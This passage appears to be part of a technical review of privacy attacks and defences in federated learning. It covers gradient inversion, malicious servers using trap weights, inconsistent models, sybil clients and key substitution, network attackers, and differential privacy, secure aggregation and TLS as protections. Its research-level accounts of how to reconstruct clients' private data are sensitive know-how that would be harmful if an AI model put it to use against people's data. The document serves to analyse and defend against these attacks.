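Regulators have had to act on this evidence. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project ended without an extension. The model used tables of patient data, whereas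 nearly all the strong evidence for the attack comes from images.

Valadi and colleagues then tested the attack on modern image networks under conditions that favoured the attacker: a single image, one training step, known labels, and a target chosen because it was vulnerable. They also gave the attacker better information, taken from the batch normalisation layers that many networks contain. These layers keep running averages of the values that pass through them, and clients may send these averages with the update. With the usual settings, the new average is 90% the old one and 10% the client's own value. The server sent out the old average, so it can compute the client's exact value as ten times the new average minus nine times the old. Adding noise to the gradients does not protect these averages, which need their own noise or have to stay on the device.

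Even so, the attack mostly failed. Of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable image. When the batch grew from one image to two, the SSIM of the reconstruction fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and the picture became noise. The attack failed completely against three object-detection networks under normal training. An older design, a variant of ResNet-18, leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small images.

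An attack may fail because the update lacks the necessary information or because the search didn't find the image. To find out which, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise to the true image and checked whether each step improved the match more than random steps of the same size. For the object detectors, random steps usually did better, so the match could not guide a search from noise to the image. However, the test could not distinguish vulnerable from resistant networks at 224 by 224 pixels, so the result for the ImageNet models shows only that this search failed, not that every search would fail.

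Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern, well-optimised systems. Guo and colleagues go further and say that clients who use large batches, train for several steps and check the model they receive need not worry about current attacks. Both conclusions depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a model of what the data look like. They warn that medical systems often use small networks and low-resolution images, conditions similar to those in which images leaked.

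The 2026 attack in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* uses two advantages that their study left out. It targets a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses position embeddings to record where each patch belongs. Clients adapt the network with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, so the server receives about 3.5 million gradient values instead of 21 million. With so few values, the search for the client's images often finds the right patches but puts them in the wrong places. The server therefore specifies a model with trainable position embeddings in every layer, whose gradients reveal the arrangement. It also uses a generative model to keep the candidate images realistic.

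The added embeddings raised the score from 15.8 to 25.9 dB for single images of 32 by 32 pixels. For faces at 128 by 128 pixels, they raised it from 11.7 to 19.5 dB, and individual people became recognisable. Larger batches still weakened the attack, which reached 21.0 dB with four images, 13.7 dB with 16 and 11.8 dB with 32. The score stayed below 14 dB when clients held 16 images and trained for two to eight local steps.

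These results are compatible with the 2025 findings. A server that uses a standard network and searches from scratch will probably recover little from a modern system. But servers normally choose the network, so resistance that depends on the architecture is weak protection. Clients would have little reason to object to the modified network, since it classified images slightly better than the original (97.8% against 97.7%). Large batches and several local steps are more dependable defences because they weakened both attacks.

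### How much noise the experiments used

Neither of the 2025 studies added noise to the updates. Three 2026 studies did, one of them on text. In *TIGER* (2026), Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues attack Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The gradient of an attention layer combines the representations of the tokens (words or parts of words), much as a fully connected layer blends its inputs. The attacker adjusts candidate tokens until their representations fit that gradient.

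| Study | Data behind the update | Clipping before noise | Standard deviation of noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouros and Liavas, three-layer network | 32 images | C = 1 | 0.0046 | Some images recognisable |
| Bouros and Liavas, VGG-16 | 32 images | C = 1 | 0.0026 | Some images recognisable |
| Kalikman and colleagues | 16 tokens | None | 0.001 | 71% token overlap |
| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | 1 image | None | 0.01 | SSIM 0.31 (0.79 without noise) |
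| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | 1 image | None | 0.1 | SSIM 0.03 |

These noise levels are far below what differential privacy normally requires. With C = 1, noise of 0.0046 gives μ = 217 for a single release, and even μ = 3 provides basically no privacy. Noise of 0.0082 still gives μ = 122, but it strongly degraded every attack on the three-layer network. Local noise with μ = 1 would be more than a hundred times stronger than that, so it should prevent these reconstructions from a single update by a wide margin.

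The tests that add noise without clipping first have no privacy guarantee, because nothing limits how much one example can change the update. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* also tests noise and clipping together, but adds the noise before clipping. That order blocked the attack (SSIM 0.03), but it provides no guarantee either, for the same reason.

The text experiments show why it is risky to choose the noise level by testing known attacks. An earlier attack, DAGER, recovered 94% of the tokens without noise and none once the noise reached 0.00001. A designer who tested only DAGER would have concluded that this amount was enough, but Kalikman and colleagues recovered 97% at the same level. With noise of 0.001 and eight texts in the batch, however, the overlap fell to 19%, and they left clipping and secure aggregation to future work. Designers could also add more noise than was used against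 the attack, because the model's accuracy in a separate fine-tuning test hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01.

### Taking part in many rounds

A client often takes part more than once, and if it adds fresh noise each time, the server can average some of that noise away. Suppose the client sends the same clipped contribution in T rounds. Averaging its messages leaves the contribution unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σC/√T. In the example with 3,072 pixel values, noise of 1 falls to 0.1 after 100 rounds and to 0.018, the same size as the signal, after 3,072 rounds.

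Privacy accounting takes this averaging into account. Under the rule for combining rounds, T rounds with local noise have μ = √T/σ, the same value as one message with noise of σC/√T. For 100 rounds with σ = 1, the total is μ = 10. The averaged noise is then still more than five times as strong as the signal in each pixel, but an attacker with a candidate image could test it almost without error.

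Real updates differ from round to round because the model changes, so a server can't simply average them. It can search for one set of images that fits the updates from every round, by minimising the total mismatch. Guo and colleagues base their theoretical analysis on this possibility and point out that clients usually share gradients many times. The privacy accounting covers this search too, because its limit applies to anything the server could compute from the noisy messages.

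The privacy accounting counts every round equally, even though the practical danger is often greatest early in training. Guo and colleagues recovered images more easily from untrained models than from well-trained ones, and in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* the attack on undefended updates weakened over 100 rounds of training. A system with local noise therefore has to limit how many rounds each client may join, or set σ high enough from the start for the client that joins most often.

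## A server that alters the model, chooses participants or adds fake clients

An honest-but-curious server has to work with whatever its clients send. In an ordinary federated system, the server also writes the model that clients train, picks the participants in each round and decides who may enrol. It can use these powers to expose one client's data without breaking the protocol. Boenisch and colleagues call such a server "occasionally malicious". It attacks in a few rounds and trains normally in the rest, so the finished model is as useful as expected.

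Google researchers showed that fake clients, or sybils, can join a real system by enrolling 189 of them in Gboard's training alongside real phones. Boenisch and colleagues expect only well-funded attackers to do this from outside, but they also consider insiders. At many companies, two or three employees can approve a code change, so a small group could make an honest operator's server attack its clients.

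### Control of the weights

Dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers an exact copy of an image if no other image in the batch activates that neuron. Neurons seldom respond to just one image in a large batch when the weights are ordinary, but a server that sets the weights can make this common. Boenisch and colleagues use "trap weights", in which half of each neuron's weights are positive and half are negative, with the negative ones larger in magnitude. Most images then produce a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neurons that do activate often respond to a single image. In a batch of 100, some images could be recovered from as many as 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons.

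*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) replaces chance with a search. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron switches on at a different threshold of the same weighted sum. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same records, except those whose sum lies between the thresholds. The server compares the two neurons' gradients to tell whether any record lies in that gap. If so, it sends more closely spaced thresholds in the next round, until each gap holds one record. With 1,000 neurons and 50 rounds, the attack recovered 99.98% of a batch of 4,096 smartphone motion records, while trap weights recovered about 2%.

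In 2026, *No More Guessing* added an algebraic test for whether the server has isolated a record, since a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as a right one. The attack recovered 2,048 census records in 11 rounds with no false reconstructions. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, also from 2026, needs only one round. The server recovers an isolated image, computes its gradient and subtracts that from the total, which can leave another image as the only one contributing to some neuron's gradient. On batches of 300 ImageNet photographs, this method recovered 12% of the images from an unaltered model and 98% when the server had chosen the biases so that each subtraction would keep isolating more images.

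These results come from updates without noise, in networks that begin with a fully connected layer. Most involve clients that send a single gradient. *No More Guessing* describes testing under privacy protections as largely unexplored. Diana and colleagues call local differential privacy the only robust defence they know of against their attack.

Noise would disrupt these methods. The search checks whether two neighbouring gradients differ, and with independent noise on every value they always do. In the subtraction method, any error in one recovered image carries over into the next. But as with the text attacks, a later method may tolerate the same noise, so only μ measures how much protection is left.

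### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the server can still influence what those updates contain. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can exploit this by sending different models to different clients in the same round. The target gets a normal model, while every other client gets one with a layer whose ReLU neurons output zero for every input. The other clients' gradients are therefore zero, and the sum equals the target's update. The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants, even if the cryptography is perfect.

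A client whose gradient is zero everywhere could notice and refuse to send it. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a less noticeable version, the canary gradient, which affects only two parameters, less than a thousandth of one percent of the network. The server trains the target's copy so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if a particular image is in the batch, and sets the other copies so that theirs is always zero. A non-zero value in the sum then indicates that the target has the image. The test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting. Its errors were false alarms, typically caused by images that resembled the one the server was looking for.

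Central noise does not help here, because the server can leave it out. Honest clients add their shares of distributed noise even when their gradients are zero, so that noise still helps. In the earlier example with 100 clients and σ = 1, μ and the noise in the sum both stay at about 1.

Pasquini and colleagues object that the server can still trace whatever leaks to one person, which aggregation was supposed to prevent. They are right about the tracing, but the published differential privacy guarantee still holds, because the calculation of μ already assumes that the attacker knows every other contribution and can subtract it. The client loses only the additional protection of being mixed with other people's data, which the guarantee does not depend on.

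*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to all clients at once. The server sends each client a different set of convolution filters, which direct the traces of that client's images to a separate part of the sum. The paper tests the attack on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 100 clients that each trained on 64 images for 40 local steps. From one securely aggregated round, the server recovered 82.7% of the 6,400 images and identified which client each came from. An earlier attack, combined with the method of Pasquini and colleagues, recovered 0.8%.

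When Zhao and colleagues added noise to a single client's update, the leakage stopped completely only at a standard deviation of 5, which they say would ruin the model. The test as described adds noise without clipping, so 5 is not a noise multiplier and gives no value of μ. The attack works better when the server scales up the filters, and clipping would limit how much this can enlarge the update. Zhao and colleagues also point out that noise accumulates when the clients' updates are summed, so 10,000 clients each adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would produce total noise with a standard deviation of 5.

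Clients could defend themselves by checking that they all received the same model, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. They would have to sign the messages they exchange, because these normally pass through the server. Even then, the server could send the same harmful model to everyone. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a cryptographic alternative that reveals an entry of the summed updates only if enough honest clients contributed to it.

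### Control of enrolment and selection

A server that can enrol sybils but not choose participants has little chance of isolating a real client. Suppose 1% of enrolled clients are sybils and the system draws 50 clients at random for each round. If a real client is drawn, the probability that the other 49 are all sybils is one in 10⁹⁸.

A server that can choose participants but cannot add fake clients must include honest clients besides its target in the round, so their updates and noise stay in the sum. However, privacy accounting can no longer rely on random sampling, and the server can select the same client repeatedly, which raises that client's total μ.

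A server that can both choose participants and add fake clients, or sybils, can fill a round with one target and sybils. It knows what every sybil sends, so it can subtract those values from the sum and obtain the target's update with only the target's own share of noise. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, even though it computes the sum correctly, because the target's contribution is the only part of the sum the server doesn't already know.

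This attack would still work if every participant had to prove that it trained correctly and added the right noise. Boenisch and colleagues explain that the fake clients could comply fully, and the server would still know their gradients and noise and could subtract both from the aggregate. Certified identities help only if someone other than the server decides who gets one.

### One target among sybils

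Boenisch and colleagues (2023) tested this attack against secure aggregation combined with distributed noise, which they considered the most promising published protection against an untrusted server. Their main image dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated rounds with 10, 100 and 1,000 participants, in which the target held a batch of 10, 20 or 100 images.

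The server selects the target and fills the remaining places with fake clients. It then sends out a six-layer fully connected network with trap weights in the first layer. The target computes its gradient, clips it at C = 1 and adds its share of the noise. The fake clients return zeros, so the sum from secure aggregation is the target's noisy gradient. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradients to obtain images.

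With σ = 0.1 and 100 participants, the target's own noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01. After the division, some of the 20 images in a batch were recognisable, while others were blends of several images or mostly noise. Trap weights produce many noisy copies of the same image, which let the server improve the results. It discarded the noisiest copies, grouped similar ones with a standard clustering method and averaged each group, which cancelled part of the noise.

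The text experiment used film reviews from the IMDB dataset. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the server recovers noisy embeddings instead of pixels. The server then matches each noisy embedding to the token whose embedding is closest. This often recovered the original text, but it worked poorly for reviews that the model already classified well, because their gradients were close to zero.

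Boenisch and colleagues tested how many sybils the attack needs by running rounds with 50 participants, each holding 20 images, and varying the number of honest clients. The table's second column follows from the formula for distributed noise, and the other results are theirs.

| Honest clients, including the target | Noise in the sum, compared with the intended amount | Target's images individually recoverable | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
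|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 86.7% | 0.015 |
| 5 | 32% | 63.3% | 0.010 |
| 10 | 45% | 40.0% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 64% | 25.0% | 0.008 |
| 30 | 78% | 13.3% | 0.007 |
| 40 | 90% | 0% | 0.007 |

Other honest clients' noise and images both help protect the target. With 10 honest clients, the sum contains traces of 200 images instead of 20, so fewer neurons respond to only one image. But the server can still isolate 40% of the target's images in that round, where sybils make up 80% of the clients. An attacker therefore benefits from controlling most of a round even if it can't control all of it.

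The percentages include every image that the server could separate from the others, however noisy the result, but only the best reconstructions were recognisable. The average signal-to-noise ratio was at most 0.015. In their clustering experiment, the researchers discarded anything below 1 as too noisy.

The noise in the illustrated examples was also weak. At σ = 0.1, a round of 100 honest clients has μ = 10, which is already almost no privacy, and isolation raises μ to about 100. With σ = 1, an isolated target would add noise of 0.1. That is more than five times the typical signal per pixel even in the attacker's best case, so the pictures would be mostly noise, though μ would still be 10 and membership inference would be almost error-free. The experiment shows that isolation removes most of the promised protection, but it exaggerates how much an attacker would see in a system that started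 with strong noise.

### Why equal noise protects examples unequally

Boenisch and colleagues noticed that some reconstructed images were much clearer than others, although the client had added equally strong noise to every gradient value. The clearer images had larger gradients, which stood out from the noise, while the noise hid smaller ones. An example's gradient is usually larger when the model gets that example badly wrong.

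Clipping limits the length of a whole layer's gradient but not each neuron's share of it, so it does not even out the differences between neurons. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, each weight gradient is about 0.018 if one neuron holds the entire gradient. If 100 neurons hold equal parts of it, each value is about 0.0018, because the squares of the values have to add up to 1. With noise of 0.01, the signal is 1.8 times the noise in the first case and 0.18 times in the second. A server could make up the difference by averaging all 100 copies, but it would first have to identify which neurons hold the same image.

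An attacker can concentrate the gradient in chosen neurons. Boenisch and colleagues added an eleventh class, which never occurs in the data, to the output of a network for CIFAR-10. They linked it strongly to some of the 1,000 neurons in the trap layer and cut its links to the rest. The model then wrongly favours the extra class, and almost all of the gradient flows through the linked neurons. With noise of 0.001, linking 100 neurons gave signal-to-noise ratios above 1.5, while linking all 1,000 gave lower ratios.

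This is consistent with differential privacy, since μ limits the worst-case leakage and individual examples can leak less. But it means that people with unusual data tend to be closest to the limit. The cascading attack showed a similar pattern without noise, as the first images it recovered were visibly darker or stranger than the rest of the batch.

### Why full local noise holds for any model

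Local noise avoids the problem of isolation because the client does not rely on anyone else's noise. Let u(θ, D) be the update that a client with data D computes from the weights θ. The client sends

m = clip(u(θ, D)) + z,  with z ~ N(0, σ²C²) in every coordinate

The server can choose θ to make u arbitrarily large or revealing, but the clipped update is never longer than C. Adding or removing the client's contribution therefore moves the centre of the message's distribution by at most C, which gives the same μ = 1/σ as with an unaltered model. This bound does not depend on θ, so the client does not need to know whether the server has altered the weights.

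The bound still holds if the server adds fake clients or chooses who takes part. Fake clients (sybils) can return zeros or anything else, but they carry no information about the client's noise z, so the server cannot use them to subtract it. The bound does not rely on random sampling, so the server gains nothing by knowing who takes part. The server can select the client repeatedly and design each new model around the client's earlier responses, but the rule for combining rounds allows for that. A client that limits how many rounds it joins therefore limits its total μ, whatever the server does.

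Altered weights can still bring an attack closer to the bound. With an unaltered model, a person's data rarely change the update by the full length C in a direction that the attacker knows in advance. A malicious server could train the weights, much as in the canary attack, so that one particular image causes such a change. An operator should therefore not choose a large μ just because attacks on ordinary models fall far short of the bound.

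A malicious server cannot get past the bound by choosing the model's weights. Wang and Li (2025) write in *Hear No Evil* that commonly used differential privacy is ineffective against SEER, an attack that trains the weights together with a secret decoder. That may be true at commonly used noise levels. If SEER recovers recognisable images from noisy updates, then μ was large or the client did not apply the clipping and noise as the theorem requires.

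Clipping each example's gradient separately can fail when the model uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the whole batch. Each record then also affects the gradients of the other examples in the batch, so clipping them separately no longer limits that record's influence. Clipping the client's whole update avoids the problem.

The argument also assumes that the client's software clips the updates, adds the noise and counts the rounds correctly. Before accepting new values of C and σ from the server, the software must check how they affect μ. The company that runs the server usually writes the app as well, and Boenisch and colleagues recommend open-source clients because users can hardly inspect the app themselves. Without a way to check the app, local noise protects users from someone who takes over the server but not from a company that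 deliberately ships an app without these protections.

### What local noise costs

Local noise lowers accuracy more than central noise does because it leaves the average much noisier. The gap is especially wide for large models that train over many rounds.

In a model with a million parameters and C = 1, a typical value in the average update is only 0.001, even if every client sends the same update of full length. If each phone takes part in 100 rounds and should end with μ = 1, σ must be 10, assuming random sampling adds no privacy. With 10,000 phones per round, central noise adds about 0.001 to each value of the average, which is about as large as the signal. Local noise adds 0.1, a hundred times as much. Reducing it to 0.001 would require 100 million phones in every round.

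Smaller models and fewer rounds narrow the gap, but few organisations can accept one this large. Boenisch and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as σ rose. They conclude that people should join only if they trust the server or add full local noise, but doubt that many operators will offer the second option. An operator that wants an accurate model has a reason to ask for less noise than a distrustful client needs.

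### Whether clients can detect an altered model

Wang and Li argue that this burden may be unnecessary, because a server cannot steal much data without leaving traces that clients can find. Some attacks insert an extra layer at the start of the network, but standard software such as PyTorch reports an error or ignores the layer if the client's own model does not contain it. Other attacks change convolution filters so that they simply copy their input, which a client can recognise because one entry in each filter is much larger than the rest. Shariati and Meybodi, who designed the cascading attack, agree that active attacks are often easy to detect.

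SEER is harder to detect because its weights come from training and show no obvious pattern. It can extract one image from a batch of 512 by singling out, for example, the darkest. Wang and Li attribute this to batch normalisation, which lets the network compare the images in a batch with one another. SEER succeeds more than 90% of the time with batch normalisation, whereas an attacker without it has to fix a brightness range in advance, and exactly one image falls inside that range in roughly 37% of batches. Many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation, and Wang and Li add that several local training steps would overwrite the server's weights.

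They also propose a general test. Before real training begins, the client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own examples and records simple statistics for the most vulnerable layers, such as the mean and maximum. It then scores the latest values by how many standard deviations they lie from the earlier ones, and refuses to take part if the score is too high. During normal training of a ResNet-18, the highest scores stayed below 4,000. Under an attack that manipulates the final layer, they reached almost 100 billion. The test took less than a second.

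The separation is very clear, but the evaluation gives detailed scores for only this attack, which an older test also caught. The timing comes from a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, not a phone. An attacker who knows the test could also train weights to pass it. *No More Guessing* already describes how to choose weights with a realistic-looking distribution and change them from round to round. Boenisch and colleagues doubt that any check can be fully reliable, because a client sees the model only occasionally and cannot know how other people's data should have changed it.

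The argument about local training steps is also inconclusive. LOKI recovered most images after 40 local steps, although it adds layers that a careful client might reject. Diana and colleagues suggest that a server could set a very low learning rate so local training hardly changes the malicious weights.

Detection is still worth having because it takes little effort and would stop careless attackers. But it only guards against altered models. A server that surrounds a client with fake clients can send an unaltered model, in which detection will find nothing wrong. For some networks, that is enough to steal the client's data. With an unaltered model, the cascading attack recovered about 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs from a noise-free gradient. The client's best protection in such a round is the noise it added itself.

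## An attacker on the network between clients and server

Clients and servers exchange messages over equipment that neither side controls, such as Wi-Fi access points, routers and internet providers' networks. An attacker who controls part of this equipment, known as a man-in-the-middle, may be able to read, replace, drop or delay messages, or only observe their timing and size. The usual protection is TLS, which works well against reading and replacing messages but does little to hide their timing and size or to stop an attacker from dropping or delaying them.

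When a client connects over TLS, the server presents a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the server's public key. The two sides then agree on secret keys for that connection, encrypt every message and attach a check value that only someone with the keys can compute. An eavesdropper cannot read the messages, and the recipient rejects any message altered in transit.

Certificates are only as reliable as the authorities that issue them. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes how a compromised authority issued a certificate for Google to the Iranian government, which could then spy on traffic to Google inside Iran until the certificate was revoked.

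### Reading messages

If updates travel without encryption, an eavesdropper's view depends on where the system adds noise. With central noise, the client sends its exact clipped update, so the eavesdropper can try gradient inversion on the same data the server receives. Central noise therefore requires an encrypted connection as well as a trustworthy server.

With local noise, the eavesdropper sees only the noisy messages that the server receives, so an eavesdropper who records every message from a client has the same total μ as the server. Recording the models that the server sends back does not increase this total, because the server computed them from the noisy messages.

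With distributed noise, the masks of secure aggregation protect against an eavesdropper more than the noise does. Without masks, the eavesdropper would see each update with only its client's small share of the noise, so μ would be about 10 in the earlier example with 100 clients and σ = 1. Masking makes each message look random. An eavesdropper who records the whole protocol can at most do what an honest-but-curious server can, which is remove the masks from the sum and see the noisy total, with μ of about 1.

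TLS protects a message only as far as the machine at the other end of the connection, and an update may pass through several such machines. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) study connected cars, whose updates cross cloud systems run by carmakers, insurers and other companies, and they count each system as a possible interception point. A company that decrypts the traffic to forward it can read the updates unless the client encrypted them separately for the final recipient.

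### Observing timing and size

TLS does not hide the network addresses, timing or approximate size of messages. Size usually reveals little because every update to the same model contains the same number of values, but compression can make the size depend on the data.

The timing of network traffic shows which clients took part in which rounds, and some privacy accounting relies on the attacker not knowing this. Timing may also reveal how much data a client holds. Under FedAvg, the number of training steps is proportional to the number of examples, so an observer who knows how fast a phone is could estimate how many examples it holds from the time between it receiving the model and sending its update.

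Adding noise to the update does not hide any of this, because the privacy guarantee covers the contents of the output and not the traffic around it. If the clients are all users of an app for a particular illness, taking part is itself revealing. Clients could hide more by padding their messages to a fixed size and sending them at fixed times, and clients that the server didn't select could send dummy messages. These measures use extra data and slow down each round.

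### Dropping or delaying messages

Encryption doesn't stop an attacker on the network from blocking messages. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who does this to make a model worse for one group of people. The attacker might jam wireless signals, reroute internet traffic or take over a router. One of their examples is a government that wants a keyboard model to perform badly in a minority language, whose speakers often live in one region and use the same networks.

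The attacker must first identify which clients matter to the targeted group. If traffic is encrypted, the attacker can see which clients take part in each round but not their updates. They also receive every intermediate model, for example by joining as an ordinary client, and hold some test data typical of the group. After each round, they measure how much the model's error on those data fell and credit the full change to every client that took part. If the error fell from 0.9 to 0.7, they credit each participant with 0.2. Over many rounds, clients with relevant data get higher average scores than the rest, and the attacker then blocks updates from the clients with the highest scores.

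Severi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (EMNIST, 100 clients), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST, 60 clients) and encyclopedia text (DBPedia-14, 60 clients). The target was one category in each dataset, and the server selected ten clients per round. The table gives the final accuracy on the target category when 15 clients held examples of it and all traffic was encrypted.

| Dataset | Clients blocked | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence | Same, with secure aggregation |
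|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 10 | 80% | 76% | 89% | 84% |
| FashionMNIST | 5 | 47% | 39% | 71% | 70% |
| DBPedia-14 | 5 | 54% | 12% | 84% | 81% |

The damage was severe only for the text data. With encrypted traffic, accuracy on another DBPedia category fell from 87% to 22%. The paper's headline figure for that category, a fall from 87% to 17%, comes from unencrypted traffic, where the attacker could score each client's update separately. Encryption made little difference here, but it helped much more on EMNIST.

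The attacker had to choose the right clients to block. In a shorter DBPedia run, blocking five random clients left accuracy on the target category almost unchanged at 54%, while blocking the five top scorers reduced it from 53% to 6%. The attack is hard to notice because, with encrypted traffic, it lowered the model's overall accuracy by only about 1% on average. Even an attacker who could see 20 of the 60 clients reduced accuracy on one clothing category by about 44% relative to its normal level.

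The first stage of the attack is itself a privacy problem. After 70 rounds of encrypted DBPedia training, the attacker's list of 15 suspects included, on average, 11.75 of the 15 clients that held the target category, while a random list would have included about four. Noise that protects each client's whole contribution would limit this inference, provided the privacy accounting does not depend on hiding who took part. Severi and colleagues added no such noise in their experiments, and little work appears to have followed up on theirs directly, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against a differentially private system.

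Their defence has the server score clients in the same way as the attacker and double the chance of selecting those that help the target group. The server can normally score clients more accurately than the attacker because it sees individual updates. Secure aggregation removes that advantage, but the defence still restored accuracy in all three rows of the table. Accuracy was higher than without the attack because the original training had drawn on too few clients from the target group.

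For this defence, the server must know which group to protect and hold test data for it. Members of the targeted group would get a better model but weaker privacy, because a client that takes part in twice as many rounds has a total μ about 1.4 times as large. The experiments did not measure this loss of privacy. Severi and colleagues also suggest recruiting more clients with similar data, which would spread the loss across more clients.

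Blocking clients also weakens distributed noise, just as accidental dropouts do, but it does not affect central or local noise. The lowest threshold that Bonawitz and colleagues consider lets a round finish if just over half the clients remain. An attacker who blocked 49 of 100 clients could therefore raise μ from 1 to about 1.4 without stopping the round. A higher threshold limits this loss of privacy but makes sabotage easier. If four fifths of the clients must remain, blocking slightly more than a fifth stops training.

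A short delay may be enough, since *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol designed for many rounds, gives one second as an example of how long a server might wait before treating a client as dropped out. The private second mask described earlier keeps a delayed update hidden if it arrives after the server has begun to repair the sum.

### Replacing messages

Without TLS or an equivalent, an attacker can send their own update in a client's name. How this affects the model depends on how the server combines updates. The attacker can also replace the model on its way to the client, which gives them the same control over the weights as a malicious server. They could send the client a model with trap weights, intercept the resulting update and extract images from it, even if the server is honest. Full local noise would still limit what they learn, just as it does for a malicious server.

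TLS prevents both kinds of replacement unless the attacker has a false certificate or the client's software fails to check it. An app can reduce the first risk by accepting only its operator's own key. TLS normally proves only the server's identity, so it doesn't stop an attacker from opening a new connection and posing as an additional client.

Gül and colleagues tested replacement attacks on a model that recognises ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting or drinking, from more than 50,000 images. Six clients trained for 120 rounds while an attacker intercepted updates and replaced them with manipulated ones. With noise during local training but no encryption, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 10.4%, about the level of guessing. With their own method, which adds homomorphic encryption so that the server can sum updates without decrypting them, accuracy was 78.2%.

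The first result is convincing, because noise hides information but does not prove who sent a message. The second does not show that homomorphic encryption stopped the attacker. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a false update, as the attacker described in the paper does. The server also rejects any round in which the model's error on test data deviates too far from its running average, and this check may explain much of the result. Two methods that limit the influence of outlying updates kept 95.2% and 92.8% accuracy without any encryption or noise. The comparison includes no system with TLS, the obvious protection against an outsider who replaces messages.

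The method also leaves part of each update readable, because clients save time by encrypting only values larger than a threshold. The clients' noise still covers the unencrypted values, but the privacy budget over all 120 rounds is ε ≈ 49, which gives very little protection against an eavesdropper.

### When the server passes on the encryption keys

TLS cannot protect secure aggregation from a man-in-the-middle attack by the server. Clients need shared secrets to create their masks, but phones usually cannot contact each other directly, so the server forwards their public keys and can replace them with its own.

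The protocol uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each client keeps one number secret and publishes another computed from it. In a toy version, each client raises 5 to the power of their secret number, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. Alice's secret is 6, so she publishes 8. Ben's is 15, so he publishes 19. Each then raises the other's public number to the power of their own secret and again keeps the remainder after division by 23. Alice uses 19⁶ and Ben uses 8¹⁵, and both get 2, which is their shared secret. With the very large numbers in real systems, someone who knows only the public values cannot feasibly work out the shared secret.

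Suppose the server picks its own secret, 13, which gives the public number 21. It sends 21 to Alice as Ben's key and to Ben as Alice's. Alice computes a shared secret of 18 and Ben computes 7. The server can compute both, using 8¹³ and 19¹³. It now shares one secret with Alice and another with Ben, while each believes they share a secret with the other.

The server can use these secrets to reproduce the masks. In the earlier example with three clients, Alice sent 17 to hide her value of 12. A server that knew her masks, 64 and 41, could subtract them and recover 12. The private mask does not protect her, because she sends its shares to the other clients encrypted with keys that the server can replace in the same way. After unmasking every update, the server can still compute the correct sum, so training continues normally and nobody notices the attack.

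TLS does not prevent key substitution by the server, because both connections lead to the server and every message arrives exactly as the server sent it. If the noise is distributed across clients, key substitution leaves each client protected only by its own share. A server that surrounds one target with sybils does the same to that target, but key substitution can expose every client in the round at once. A client that adds full local noise loses no more privacy than the published guarantee allows.

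The clients therefore need a way to check each other's keys that the server does not control. In the 2016 version of their protocol, Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that the server could carry out this attack and accepted the risk, arguing that it is practically unavoidable for phones that cannot authenticate one another. They added that the code for the key exchange is small enough for outsiders to audit, and that a third party or trusted hardware could run it. Someone who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing, even with a complete log of the earlier traffic. Clients are thus well protected against a later intruder, but they have little protection from an operator who plans the attack unless someone else actually runs or checks the exchange.

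*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents one variant of its protocol for honest-but-curious attackers and another for servers that may break the protocol's rules. The second variant requires a public key infrastructure, which the paper describes as a public bulletin board where each client can register a signing key only for itself. Clients sign the keys they use for masking, and the other clients check those signatures against the board. The server still forwards the keys, but it cannot substitute its own because it cannot forge a client's signature.

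Signature checks may not be enough if the server can register fake clients. Gilbert describes a server that enrols enough of them to fill a round and then tells each real client that the fake ones are its only partners. The fake clients' keys all pass the signature check because their registrations are valid. The board must therefore also limit how many identities the server can obtain.

Gilbert argues that no secure aggregation protocol can withstand a fully malicious server without a trusted third party, because such a server can impersonate every participant except the targeted client and subtract their contributions from the total. The argument is sound, so better cryptography alone cannot remove the need for outside evidence that the other participants are real. However, the subtraction does not remove any noise that the client added.

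Later systems obtain this evidence in different ways. Fed-BioMed, a framework for medical research described in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024), assumes that participants exchange public keys offline or through a public key infrastructure. This is realistic for a few hospitals that already know each other, but not for millions of phones.

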